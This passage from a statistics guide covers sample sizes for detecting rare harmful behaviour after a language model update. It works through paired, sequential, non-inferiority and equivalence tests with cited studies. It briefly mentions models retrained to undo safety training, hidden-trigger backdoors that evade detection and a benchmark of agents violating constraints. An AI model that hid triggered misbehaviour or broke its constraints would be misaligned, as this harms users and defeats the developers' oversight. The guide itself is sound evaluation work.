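The exact version of the test raises fewer false alarms than its 5% target allows. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated an average false-alarm rate of only 2% across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed split from the one-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For a new behaviour, this correction lowers the p-value of four failures to none from 1/16 to 1/32, which is below 5%.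 Four failures are then enough, and the required sample falls from 670,000 prompts to about 550,000. But they studied two-sided tests, so a developer who uses the one-sided version should first simulate its false-alarm rate at the planned sample size.

A developer can also check before running a test whether it could produce a significant result. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, studied methods that replace a language model's answer when the model seems unsure of it. Such a method can only help on questions the model first got wrong. One set had only four such questions, while a two-sided test needed at least six discordant pairs (questions where exactly one of the two answers is right), so even a perfect method could not have produced a significant result.

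The same check rules out many comparisons of rare behaviours. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 prompts through both versions, and the update introduces a behaviour at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The chance of seeing the five failures needed to raise an alarm is about 1 in 5 billion. Even if the rate were a hundred times higher, at 1 in 1,000, the test would raise an alarm only 18% of the time, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the update is safe.

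### Finding small drops in accuracy

Paired testing works well on ordinary benchmarks. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided McNemar test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model had reduced its accuracy. They compared 17 variants with the originals, on up to 25,282 questions each. Four variants involved changes that in theory should have made no difference, such as moving the model to other hardware or running it again. On 1.3% to 2.8% of questions, these variants still changed whether the answer was correct, but some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, and the test flagged none of the four.

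Two variants of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both storing some of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, show why the direction of the changes matters more than their number. The first changed the result on 8.7% of questions with no loss of accuracy. The second changed 9.0%, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points (p ≈ 0.00002) because roughly 1,240 questions went from right to wrong and only 1,040 from wrong to right. A test that treated the original model's answers and the second variant's as independent would have overestimated the uncertainty and might have missed the loss.

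The smallest drop that Kübler and colleagues count as detected was 0.29 points, in a 70-billion-parameter model. The evidence for this drop is weaker because its p-value was 2.5%, and testing 17 variants at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average even if none had lost accuracy.

They also give a formula for the test's power. If d is the share of prompts that are discordant and δ is the net change in the rate, an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate takes about

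N = 6.18 × d / δ²

prompts. For a fixed net change, more discordant pairs make the change harder to detect, because improvements and deteriorations that cancel out add only noise. For a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000, δ is 1 in 100,000 and d is at most 3 in 100,000, so N is about 1.85 million. This is almost the same as for separate samples. Where the 8-billion-parameter model produced about 2,280 discordant pairs on 25,282 questions, the running example would produce at most about 55 on 1.85 million prompts.

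### When pairing saves outputs

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured the benefit of pairing in 40 comparisons between five open models, using public benchmark results. The formula for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test, and the ratio was between 1.60 and 2.75 for the middle half of the comparisons. A similar reduction in sample size is unlikely for rare harmful behaviour because of the variance of the paired difference.

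On each prompt, the difference between the two results is 1 if only the updated version fails, −1 if only the previous version does, and 0 otherwise. Its square is therefore 1 on discordant pairs and 0 on all others. If each version's output is drawn independently, the probability of a discordant pair is

E[q0(1 − q1) + q1(1 − q0)] = p0 + p1 − 2E[q0·q1]

When both versions are run once on each prompt, the variance of the per-prompt difference is the probability that exactly one version fails, p0 + p1 − 2E[q0·q1], minus (p1 − p0)². Here p0 and p1 are the versions' overall failure rates, and q0 and q1 are their failure probabilities on a given prompt. The squared term is negligible when the behaviour is rare. With separate samples the variance would be about p0 + p1, so using the same prompts reduces it by about 2E[q0·q1]. This reduction is large only if both versions often fail on the same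 individual prompts.

Pairing helps little if the two versions fail on the same kind of prompt but rarely on the same individual prompts. In the running example's medication case, both versions fail on 0.08% of medication questions and nowhere else. When one version fails on a prompt, the other has a 0.08% chance of failing on it too, so pairing reduces the required sample by only 0.08%. If both versions failed only on a few particular prompts, and half the time on those, pairing would halve the required sample. To match Kotawala's median factor of 2.15, both would have to fail about 53% of the time on every prompt where they ever fail.

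Two model versions often fail on nearly the same benchmark questions, since many questions are easy or hard for both. The same may be true of some harmful behaviours, for example when a certain phrase reliably triggers the same bad reply from both versions. But even complete overlap has limited value if the rate has changed. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the updated version must fail on some prompts where the previous one doesn't, so testing both on the same prompts can reduce the variance of the estimated difference by at most a factor of three.

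Pairing is still worth doing, since it requires no extra samples when the developer has to sample both versions anyway. But the developer should plan the sample size as if pairing did not reduce it, unless repeated outputs on the failing prompts show a large overlap. Kotawala also warns against the common mistake of multiplying a power calculator's sample size by one minus the correlation. Several calculators report the size per model, so this gives only half the number needed for a paired test. In an example comparing accuracies of 65% and 60%, the shortcut gave 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

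Another way to reduce the number of outputs a benchmark needs is to drop questions whose result is unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on each question of one large benchmark and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the benchmark and kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which two cheaper variants gave a different result. The method would be dangerous for rare behaviours because the previous version would pass all ten runs on almost every prompt. The filter would therefore remove most of the prompts on which the update might introduce a new failure.

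### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

With samples this large, a developer will want to check the results along the way and stop once a regression is clear. Repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level this way raises the false alarm rate well above 5%, because every check is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports an experiment on detecting drift in evaluation pipelines in which a standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms in 75% of data streams with no drift on one dataset and 67% on another.

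Richter and colleagues avoid this problem with a sequential test that expresses the evidence as a gambler's winnings.

1. Both versions answer the same prompt, and a scoring function gives each output a behaviour score between 0 and 1. Call the scores s0 for the previous version and s1 for the updated one.
2. A small neural network, φ, assigns a number between −½ and ½ to every possible score. It has been trained only on earlier prompts, to give high numbers to scores typical of the previous version and low numbers to scores typical of the updated one.
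3. The betting score for the prompt is (1 + φ(s0) − φ(s1)) / e^ε, where ε is a tolerance that the developer chooses in advance. If any change at all matters, ε is 0 and the denominator is 1.
4. The gambler's wealth starts at 1 and is multiplied by each betting score in turn.
5. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the test stops and reports a change. For a 5% false-alarm rate, that means a wealth of 20. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores as well, and the test moves on to the next prompt.

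Suppose the network has learned to assign 0.3 to harmless scores and −0.3 to toxic ones. A prompt on which only the updated version is toxic multiplies the wealth by 1.6, and one on which only the previous version is toxic multiplies it by 0.4. If nothing has changed, these two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks it.

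The tolerance ε allows for small changes. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two versions as the largest average value of φ(s0) − φ(s1) that any permitted network could achieve. If that distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1, so the guarantee still holds.

### The toxicity experiments

Richter and colleagues made the copies mentioned earlier by training Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 50,000 examples of unsafe responses, which undid their safety training. They saved ten copies of each model at different stages of this process. The prompts came from a public collection designed to elicit toxic text, and Google's Perspective tool scored the outputs for toxicity. They ran the test 48 times on each copy with ε set to 0. The more a copy had changed, the fewer samples the test needed.

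In another experiment, the researchers trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of ordinary tasks such as translation and writing code, to see whether toxicity would change as a side effect. It rose in all five. The most toxic version had been trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, and it was even more toxic than a version that other developers had trained to refuse less. Changing only Llama 3's sampling settings produced a distance of 0.0038. With that distance as the tolerance, the test detected all five versions in all 24 runs of up to 4,000 samples. As the tolerance approached a version's actual distance from the original, the detection rate fell towards zero, as it should.

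They also compared their test with a standard test repeated after every batch of 25 samples. On unchanged models, the standard test's false-alarm rate was 8.3% for two of the three models and zero for the third, while their test's rate was never above 4.2%. With 24 runs per model, that is at most two false alarms per model for the standard test and at most one for theirs, so the mathematical guarantee is a stronger reason to use the betting method than this comparison is.

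Richter and colleagues conclude that the test can detect changed behaviour using hundreds of prompts. They add that it isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears.

### The limit for a rare yes-or-no behaviour

A behaviour that is either present or absent is scored 1 or 0. When both versions behave alike on a prompt, φ(s0) equals φ(s1) and, with ε at 0, the betting test's wealth doesn't change. Only discordant pairs, where the versions behave differently, can increase it. Since φ stays between −½ and ½, each discordant pair multiplies the wealth by less than 2. Four therefore leave it below 16, and at least five are needed to reach 20.

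This is the same minimum as for the test with a fixed sample size. If the previous version never fails and the updated one fails once in 100,000 outputs, getting five discordant pairs takes 500,000 prompts on average. The test would need more than that, because the network has to be trained on some failures before it learns to bet on them. Richter and colleagues used at most 2,000 outputs per run on the retrained copies, and at this rate a sample of that size has a 2% chance of containing even one failure.

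A doubling takes longer to detect, because failures from the previous version reduce the wealth. If the developer knows what size of increase to look for, they can fix the bets in advance instead of training a network. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes such a test, which multiplies the wealth by each observation's probability under the suspected change divided by its probability under no change. To look for a doubling, the developer would multiply the wealth by 4/3 when only the updated version fails and by 2/3 when only the previous version does.

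If the rate has doubled from 1 to 2 in 100,000 and pairing saves no prompts, the developer must allow for roughly 80 discordant pairs to have an 80% chance of the wealth reaching 20. That takes 2.7 million prompts, compared with 1.8 million for a fixed-size test. But the developer can stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and the average test would end after fewer than 50 pairs. A test that doesn't assume a particular size of change needs more prompts. On one benchmark, Kotawala found that such a test needed 2.15 times the fixed sample (the match with the median saving from pairing is a coincidence).

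The tolerance ε also has to be far smaller than the 0.0038 used in the toxicity experiments. For the example's limit of 1 in 100,000, it has to be well below 0.00001, or 0. With ε at 0.0038, an update could introduce a harmful reply in 1 of every 1,000 turns, or 10,000 a day, and remain within the tolerance. Each prompt on which the versions agree also shrinks the wealth by 0.38%, so 182 such prompts halve it. A discordant pair can at most double it. The wealth therefore shrinks unless more than about 1 prompt in 182 is discordant, which is 550 times the limit.

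The toxicity test needs only hundreds of prompts because the retraining shifted the scores of many outputs, so almost every prompt provided some evidence. Testing for a rare yes-or-no behaviour takes more prompts because nearly all of them provide no evidence, and stopping early cannot reduce the number needed to see the first five failures.

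## Showing that the updated version is no worse

A test for an increase in a rare behaviour can find nothing either because the update caused no increase or because the sample was too small to detect one. A developer who releases whenever the test finds no increase treats these two cases alike. To justify a release, they need a test that passes only when the data show that any increase is small enough to accept.

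### Three release rules

Zhang and colleagues compare three rules a developer might follow. Each rule uses a margin m, which the developer sets before the test as the largest increase in the rate they will tolerate. The sample then gives a measured increase d and its standard error s, the typical size of the sampling error in d.

| Rule | Release the update if |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | d ≤ m |
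| No detected harm | d − 1.645s ≤ m |
| Non-inferiority | d + 1.645s ≤ m |

The no-detected-harm rule blocks an update only if even the low end of the plausible range lies above the margin. The non-inferiority rule releases it only if the high end lies within the margin. A smaller sample widens the range, which makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder. The no-detected-harm rule therefore gives a team that wants its update released a reason to test it as little as possible.

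Suppose the margin is 1 in 100,000 and the developer draws 1.24 million turns from each version, so the margin equals 12.4 extra failures. The previous version fails 12 times and the updated one fails 18 times. The measured increase is 6, with a standard error of √(12 + 18), or about 5.5, so the plausible range runs from −3 to 15. The developer would release the update under the point-estimate and no-detected-harm rules, but would keep the previous version under the non-inferiority rule, because the true increase could well be more than 12.4.

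If 3,000 turns from each version contained no failures, the update would again be released under the first two rules. But 3,000 turns without a failure only show that the updated version's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and that bound is 100 times the margin.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often each rule makes this mistake. They simulated an update tested on 32 slices of 512 examples each, and set the tolerance at an average fall in score of 0.02. The score fell by 0.022 on one slice and improved on the other 31. In 20,000 trials, this harmful update passed the point-estimate rule 40.9% of the time, the no-detected-harm rule 99.7%, and an exact non-inferiority test 2.6%.

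The harmful slice was only just beyond the tolerance, which is the hardest case to detect. With a single slice, the no-detected-harm rule released the update in 92.7% of trials. This rose to 99.7% with 32 slices because the rule then divided its 5% false-alarm rate among them, as is usual with many tests. This correction limits false alarms on good updates but makes real harm harder to detect. The problem also extends beyond borderline cases. The slice would have had to fall by about 0.053, more than two and a half times the tolerance, before the rule blocked the update in 80% of trials.

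*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine newer models and their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The misalignment rate rose in four pairs and fell in five, but four of the nine changes were within sampling noise, so the results do not show that those four newer models are as safe as their predecessors. Even a model that behaved well in all 40 scenarios could have a true misalignment rate of 7%.

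### The non-inferiority test step by step

The test reverses the usual burden of proof, because it presumes that the update is worse until the data show otherwise.

1. The developer fixes the margin m.
2. They take as the starting hypothesis that the rate has risen by m or more.
3. They sample both versions and compute the 95% upper confidence bound on the increase, which for reasonably large counts is d + 1.645s.
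4. If the bound is below m, they reject the starting hypothesis and can release the update. Otherwise they keep the previous version.

An update that raises the rate by exactly m passes about 5% of the time, and a more harmful one passes less often. Power here means the chance that an acceptable update passes. For 80% power with separate samples, the number of turns needed from each version is approximately

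n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (m − (p1 − p0))²

In the running example, suppose both versions fail once in 100,000 turns and the margin is also 1 in 100,000. The squared term is 6.18, the bracket is 0.00002 and the denominator is 0.00001², so n is about 1.24 million turns per version.

A sample of that size contains only about 12 failures from each version, which makes the formula less accurate. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China*, which gives a formula of this kind for medical trials, restricts it to rates that are not close to 0% or 100%. If the previous version never fails and the updated one fails once in 100,000 turns, the increase equals the margin and the update should pass 5% of the time, but it passes 7.5%. A more careful method, which calculates the standard error as if the increase were exactly at the margin,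 needs about 1.4 million turns per version.

The required sample depends heavily on the updated version's true rate. If the update has halved the rate, around half a million turns per version are enough, but if it has raised the rate to 1.5 in 100,000, which is still within the margin, the developer needs more than 6 million. An update that raises the rate most of the way to the margin's limit will usually fail the test, even though the developer's own standard allows it.

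The test needs fewer outputs when the updated version almost never fails. The increase cannot be larger than p1, so the 299,572 outputs without the behaviour that establish the absolute limit also establish this margin. This gives a quick check on any claim of non-inferiority, because when neither version shows the behaviour, the test needs at least 3/m outputs from the updated version, where m is the margin.

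### Many slices, or many candidates

An average can hide harm to one group of users, so a developer may require the updated version to pass a non-inferiority test on every slice. As with the limits on 20 behaviours, the developer does not need to correct for the number of tests, because a version that is too harmful on one slice still has to pass that slice's test.

Good updates can fail this kind of test when there are many slices with too few examples in each. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the update slightly improved performance on every slice. With 512 examples per slice, it passed 96% of the time when there was one slice, 69% when there were eight and 24% when there were 32. With 2,048 examples per slice, it passed essentially every time.

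Rare behaviour requires much larger samples. If the developer in the running example wants the same margin of 1 in 100,000 within each of 32 slices, and an 80% chance that an unchanged version passes them all, each slice needs about 3.4 million turns, or roughly 110 million turns per version. That is 11 days' traffic. The developer could instead set the margin as a number of harmful replies. In a slice with 1% of the traffic, an extra 100 harmful replies a day is an increase of 1 in 1,000, which 3,000 outputs with no harmful replies can rule out. But this margin accepts a risk for users in that slice 100 times as high as the overall limit.

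Testing several candidate versions requires a correction for the number of tests. A training run produces many checkpoints (saved copies of the model at different stages), and a developer might test them all and release any that passes. Each harmful candidate then has a chance of passing by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the tolerance. When they tested each at the 5% level and released any that passed, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Testing each at the 0.05% level instead (5% divided by 100) reduced this to 3.0%. Their candidates passed or failed independently, but neighbouring checkpoints tend to behave alike, so the 97.5% figure would probably be lower in practice.

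Dividing the 5% among 20 checkpoints leaves 0.25% for each and raises the sample in the running example from 1.24 million turns per version to about 2.7 million. It usually takes fewer samples to choose one checkpoint using separate development data and then test only that one on fresh outputs. Another valid method is to fix an order in advance, test each checkpoint at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. Retesting a repaired version on the same prompts also counts as searching over candidates.

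Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on real data, with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They treated each digit as a slice and tolerated a fall of 3 percentage points in accuracy. The candidates were blends of the original network and a further-trained copy. In all ten runs the procedure kept the original. In the five runs where the further training covered every digit, the blends had slightly higher average accuracy on separate images than the original did.

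The sample was far too small. Each digit had 35 to 37 test images, and the test used Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score with a known range and so allows for the most variable data possible. With 36 images, a candidate would have had to score about 38 points higher than the original to pass, which is impossible when the original is over 90% accurate. Reducing the allowance for sampling error to 3 points would take about 6,658 images per digit, but the whole dataset has only 1,797.

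A more sensitive test would not have solved the experiment's problem, because a candidate that was truly 3 points worse would still have agreed with the original on all 36 images a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues have not yet applied the procedure to a language model, so we don't know how often it would release a useful update in practice.

### When a change in either direction matters

An equivalence test also rules out a large fall. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the most common version, two one-sided tests (TOST).

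1. The researcher sets a lower and an upper bound, such as −m and +m.
2. One test asks whether the data rule out an increase of m or more.
3. The other asks whether they rule out a decrease of m or more.
4. The researcher concludes that the two are equivalent only if both tests succeed.

This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. As with slices, no further correction is needed because both tests have to pass.

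Checking for a safety regression usually requires only one of these tests, because only a rise in harmful replies is a concern. Lakens notes that a researcher can drop the other bound, which leaves a non-inferiority test. Both tests are needed for a behaviour such as refusal, where a fall may mean that the model now helps with dangerous requests and a rise may mean that it refuses harmless ones. Both are also needed to show that two models are interchangeable.

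Testing against both bounds requires a larger sample. If the true difference is zero, sampling error can push the result past either bound, so each test must pass 90% of the time for both to pass 80% of the time. The planning formula then uses 1.282 instead of 0.842, which multiplies the sample size by 1.39. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, and Lakens give the same rule.

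### Claims that a compressed model is equivalent

Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, then describe the loss of quality as negligible, which is a claim that the updated model is equivalent to the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined how well such claims are supported, and found 16 eligible ones in research papers, official model descriptions and software documentation. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured afterwards. None came with the question-by-question results a reader would need to repeat the comparison.

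The evaluations were often large. Five of the 16 claims came with too little information to assess. Singh applied a margin of 2 percentage points to the other 11, and ten of them were based on enough questions for that margin. Singh chose the margin, though, and it is generous.

Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models from public records. The median share of questions that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right was 12%, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 points. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

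Most of the comparisons were inconclusive. About 69% of the older models and 78% of the newer ones showed neither a detectable difference nor equivalence within 2 points. A developer would have released all of these models under a rule that required only no detected harm, but none under a rule that required equivalence within 2 points.

For planning, Singh uses the formula

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

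where d is now the share of questions on which exactly one of the models is right. This is the formula that Kübler and colleagues use for detecting a drop, with the margin in place of the drop. It explains why a hard exam can need fewer questions than an easy one. For a margin of 2 points, Singh's tables give 749 questions for GPQA, a very difficult science test, and 2,164 for the broader and easier MMLU, because compression changed the result on 4.8% of questions in one and 14% in the other. The same formula gives the 1.24 million turns of the running example, where at most 2 in 100,000 prompts are discordant.

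However, Singh presents these counts as giving 80% power for a two-sided equivalence test, which requires a constant of 1.282 instead of 0.842. Singh justifies the 1.645 in the appendix but does not address the 0.842. The published counts give about 60% power. In Singh's main example, two compressed versions of one model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 questions. Singh says that establishing equivalence would take 2,730 questions, but the corrected figure is about 3,780.

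The correction changes one of the audit's results. The paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used compression method, tested 1,838 questions. Singh calculated that it needed between 1,364 and 4,328, depending on how often the two models disagreed, which left open whether the test was large enough. After correction the range starts at about 1,890, so the test was too small even at the low end. The other ten claims still pass. Anyone planning a one-sided non-inferiority test can use Singh's tables without correction.

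Singh's experiments also show why a non-inferiority result applies only to the exact model tested. Compression uses a sample of text to calibrate the smaller model. In five of eight comparisons between two compression methods, drawing a different calibration sample from the same source changed which method performed better. If the developer repeats the compression or training with a different random seed, the earlier result does not cover the new model.

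### Choosing the margin

A margin can be absolute, such as 1 additional failure in 100,000 turns, or relative, such as less than double the previous version's failure rate. The table gives the number of turns needed from each version for about 80% power if the update has not changed the failure rate.

| Rate of both versions | Absolute margin of 1 in 100,000 | Relative margin: less than double |
|---|---|---|
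| 1 in 1 million | about 474,000 (updated version only) | about 26 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1.24 million | about 2.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 12.4 million | about 260,000 |

Common behaviours need large samples under an absolute margin because their ordinary fluctuations can hide a small increase. Under a relative margin, the test needs about 52 failures in total, so rarer behaviours need larger samples. In the middle row, both margins allow the same increase, but the relative one needs twice the sample size because the developer has to estimate the previous rate to know what double that rate would be.

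Under an absolute margin of 1 in 100,000, a behaviour that occurs 10 times a day could rise to 110 times a day. Under a relative margin of double the old rate, one that occurs 1,000 times a day could rise to almost 2,000. The absolute margin is the better basis for a release decision because it limits the number of people harmed, but a large relative rise is a good reason to investigate. If the previous version never shows the behaviour, a relative margin allows no increase, and no finite sample can establish that there has been none.

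The margin in the running example equals the whole limit, so a version already at the limit could double its failures and still count as no worse. The developer should therefore test the absolute limit as well. A margin of 10 extra failures a day would be more protective, but it would require 124 million turns per version, because dividing the margin by ten multiplies the sample by a hundred. Even with a small margin, declines can add up over successive updates. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every update with one fixed reference version, or setting a total allowance that all updates share. They also point out that a version can pass on every slice yet be slightly worse on all of them, so a developer who wants no overall decline has to test for that separately.

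Medicine has a good model for setting margins. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, chosen because that is the point at which patients with back pain say they feel slightly better instead of the same. The margin depends on what patients report, not on how many of them a trial can enrol.

When no such standard exists, Lakens says psychologists can fall back on the smallest effect that their resources allow them to study. This would be a bad rule for safety, because the less a developer tested, the more harm the margin would allow. A developer who could test only 3,000 outputs would adopt a margin of about 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 extra harmful replies a day. Zhang and colleagues say that tolerances should be based on what they mean in the application, not on the uncertainty of the candidate for release. For the same reason, the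 team whose update is waiting for approval should not set the margin.

A margin also cannot be worked out from the results. Singh first applied the 2-point margin to every claim and found one that rested on too few questions. Singh then treated the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin. This raised the count to four, which stood in the published audit for ten days. Singh withdrew this method because a measured difference is not a tolerance that anyone had adopted, and the count returned to one.

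### A margin far wider than the harm

Speculative decoding speeds up a large language model by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, used equivalence tests to check whether an unsafe draft model could make the final output less safe. The study compared outputs with and without the technique on sets of 50 to 285 prompts, using an equivalence margin of ±3 percentage points. Of the 27 comparisons, 25 passed. The other two showed no difference, but the approximation used to compute the interval failed.

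A margin of 3 points is reasonable for a refusal rate of around 80% but far too wide for a rare harm. In the running example, it would allow 300,000 additional harmful replies a day, which is 3,000 times the limit. The smaller prompt sets could not support even this margin without an approximation. If the true change were 3 points, there would still be a 22% chance that all 50 prompts in a set gave the same result with and without the technique.

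The study has better evidence than these tests. Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers, and the system's 4,006 outputs matched those with the ordinary draft model character for character. As a sample, 4,006 identical outputs show at best that fewer than 0.075% would differ, which is still 75 times the example's limit. The algorithm gives a stronger reason to expect no effect. At temperature 0 with strict checking, the large model keeps a proposed token only if it would have produced that token itself, so apart from rounding differences the draft model affects only the speed.

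## Repeated prompts and grader mistakes

The sample sizes given so far assume that every output is an independent trial and every label is correct. A developer who samples 100 outputs from each of 1,000 prompts has 100,000 outputs, but these may carry no more information than 17,000 independent ones, or 1,000 in the worst case. If a model grades them for a rare behaviour, most of the outputs it flags will be harmless.

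### What repeated outputs are worth

Each prompt has its own probability of failure, so outputs on the same prompt tend to agree. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly. It is 0 if every prompt is equally risky and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. When a developer adds up m outputs on one prompt, the total has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times a variance. The variance of the estimated rate is therefore larger than for independent outputs by the factor

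1 + (m − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and dividing the number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size. With 1,000 prompts, 100 outputs per prompt and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so the 100,000 outputs give about as much information as 16,800 independent outputs.

For a rare behaviour, ρ is very nearly the probability that a second output on a prompt fails, given that the first one did. Even a correlation of 0.05, where this happens one time in 20, reduces the effective sample size by 83% here. More repeats help little, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit equal to the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 20,000 here.

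Published correlations are often higher. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 with 20 outputs per prompt, which gave its 2,400 outputs an effective sample size of 407. Neither study measured a rare harmful behaviour, for which the correlation could be much lower or much higher.

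The standard treatment of this problem for language models comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Its clustered standard error starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of results in the same cluster. The term is positive when both results lie on the same side of the average. The developer doesn't need to know ρ in advance. A cluster can also contain more than one prompt. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the clustered error on it was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions provided only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. Harmful prompts written from one template can form a cluster in the same way. Kaur counts a human attacker's whole session as one trial if each attempt builds on the last.

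Test reports often don't make clear whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes five responses to each of 328 prompts and reports four cases of harm. The four cases are prompts, so the sample size is 328, and the 95% interval for the share of prompts that produced harmful responses is 0.33% to 3.09%. The card does not give the share of responses that were harmful, which is what users experience. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, between 0.24% and 1.2% of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

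### A clean sample from too few prompts

Clustered standard errors don't help when nothing fails, because every result then equals the average and the formula gives a standard error of zero. The sample also contains no information about ρ, because there are no failures to check for clustering.

Suppose 0.3% of prompts always trigger the behaviour and the rest never do. The chance that 1,000 randomly drawn prompts include none of them is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. In that case, the developer would see no failures however many outputs they drew on each prompt. So 100 clean outputs on each of 1,000 prompts leave an upper bound of about 0.3%, the same as one clean output on each.

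The bound is lower if the vulnerable prompts fail only some of the time. Let each of them fail with probability c. Then m outputs expose a vulnerable prompt with probability 1 − (1 − c)^m, and with N prompts and no failures the upper bound on the behaviour rate is about

3c / (N × [1 − (1 − c)^m])

| How often a vulnerable prompt fails | Bound from 1,000 prompts, 100 outputs each | Bound from 100,000 prompts, one output each |
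|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of outputs | 1 in 31,800 | 1 in 33,400 |
| 5% | 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 33,400 |
| 50% | 1 in 670 | 1 in 33,400 |
| Always | 1 in 330 | 1 in 33,400 |

Repeating a prompt adds almost as much information as using a new one until m approaches 1/c, after which further repeats add almost none. With one output per prompt, the bound doesn't depend on c, so the developer needs no assumption about how failures cluster. Establishing the running example's limit of 1 in 100,000 without such an assumption takes 299,572 different prompts.

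Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the rule of three gives only a rough guide, because the design effect describes variance and not the chance of a clean sample. For ρ = 0.05, this method gives a bound of 3/16,800, or 1 in 5,600. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the prompts' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution. With the same ρ, that model gives a bound of 1 in 11,800. The table's second row also has a ρ of about 0.05 but gives 1 in 6,600, so the correlation alone does not determine the bound.

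### More prompts or more outputs per prompt

Where some failures do occur and the developer wants a precise estimate of the rate, the best number of repeats depends on what a prompt costs. Let B be the variance of the failure probability between prompts, and W the average variance of a single output around its own prompt's probability. Zhou and colleagues write the variance of the estimated rate as

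(B + W/m) / N

Repeats shrink only the second term, while new prompts shrink both. If a prompt costs P to obtain and an output costs G to generate and grade, the total cost is N(P + mG). Multiplying variance by cost gives

BP + WG + mBG + WP/m

The first two terms don't depend on m. The third rises with m and the fourth falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

m = √(WP / BG) = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ × P/G )

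If prompts are free, as they nearly are for a company that samples them from its own traffic, the developer should draw one output on each. If an expert has to write each prompt at ten times the cost of an output, the best number is about 14 outputs per prompt when ρ is 0.05 and about three when it is 0.5. These numbers minimise the variance of the estimate, but they don't help with the problem in the table's last row, where only the number of prompts matters.

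Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, measured how the balance between questions and repeats affects precision in a system that answers questions from documents it searches for. They compared two search strategies using three designs, each of which used about 34 million tokens. With 446 questions, two searches per question and one answer per search, the standard error of the comparison was 1.03 points. With 298 questions and three searches each, it was 1.18. With 174 questions, two searches and five answers per search, it was 1.54. When they counted money instead of tokens, they could not tell whether more questions or more answers gave better value, whatever the price of a search.

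Some repetition is still useful for measuring ρ. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem, but nearly all of those runs would not show a rare behaviour. A more efficient way is to draw one output per prompt, then rerun the prompts that failed many times. The share of new outputs that fail estimates ρ, because a prompt's chance of being selected for reruns is proportional to its failure probability.

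Clustering can help when both versions answer the same prompts. *Who Gets Named* points out that a prompt's own riskiness then affects both models, so widening the error of the comparison by the design effect would correct it in the wrong direction. This applies to a test of whether the versions behave identically. To estimate the net change on new prompts, the developer should compute one difference per prompt and treat the prompt as the unit of analysis, as in Miller's paired formula. If the update makes a few prompts fail every time, the differences cluster just as the failures do. They can also cluster by topic. Kotawala checked nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard based on 12,032 exam questions. The exam was too small to separate four of the pairs reliably, and that number rose to six when the calculation allowed for correlation within each of 14 subjects.

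### What a grader's false alarms do to a rare rate

Let S be the grader's sensitivity and F its false-positive rate. The share of outputs it flags is

S × p + F × (1 − p)

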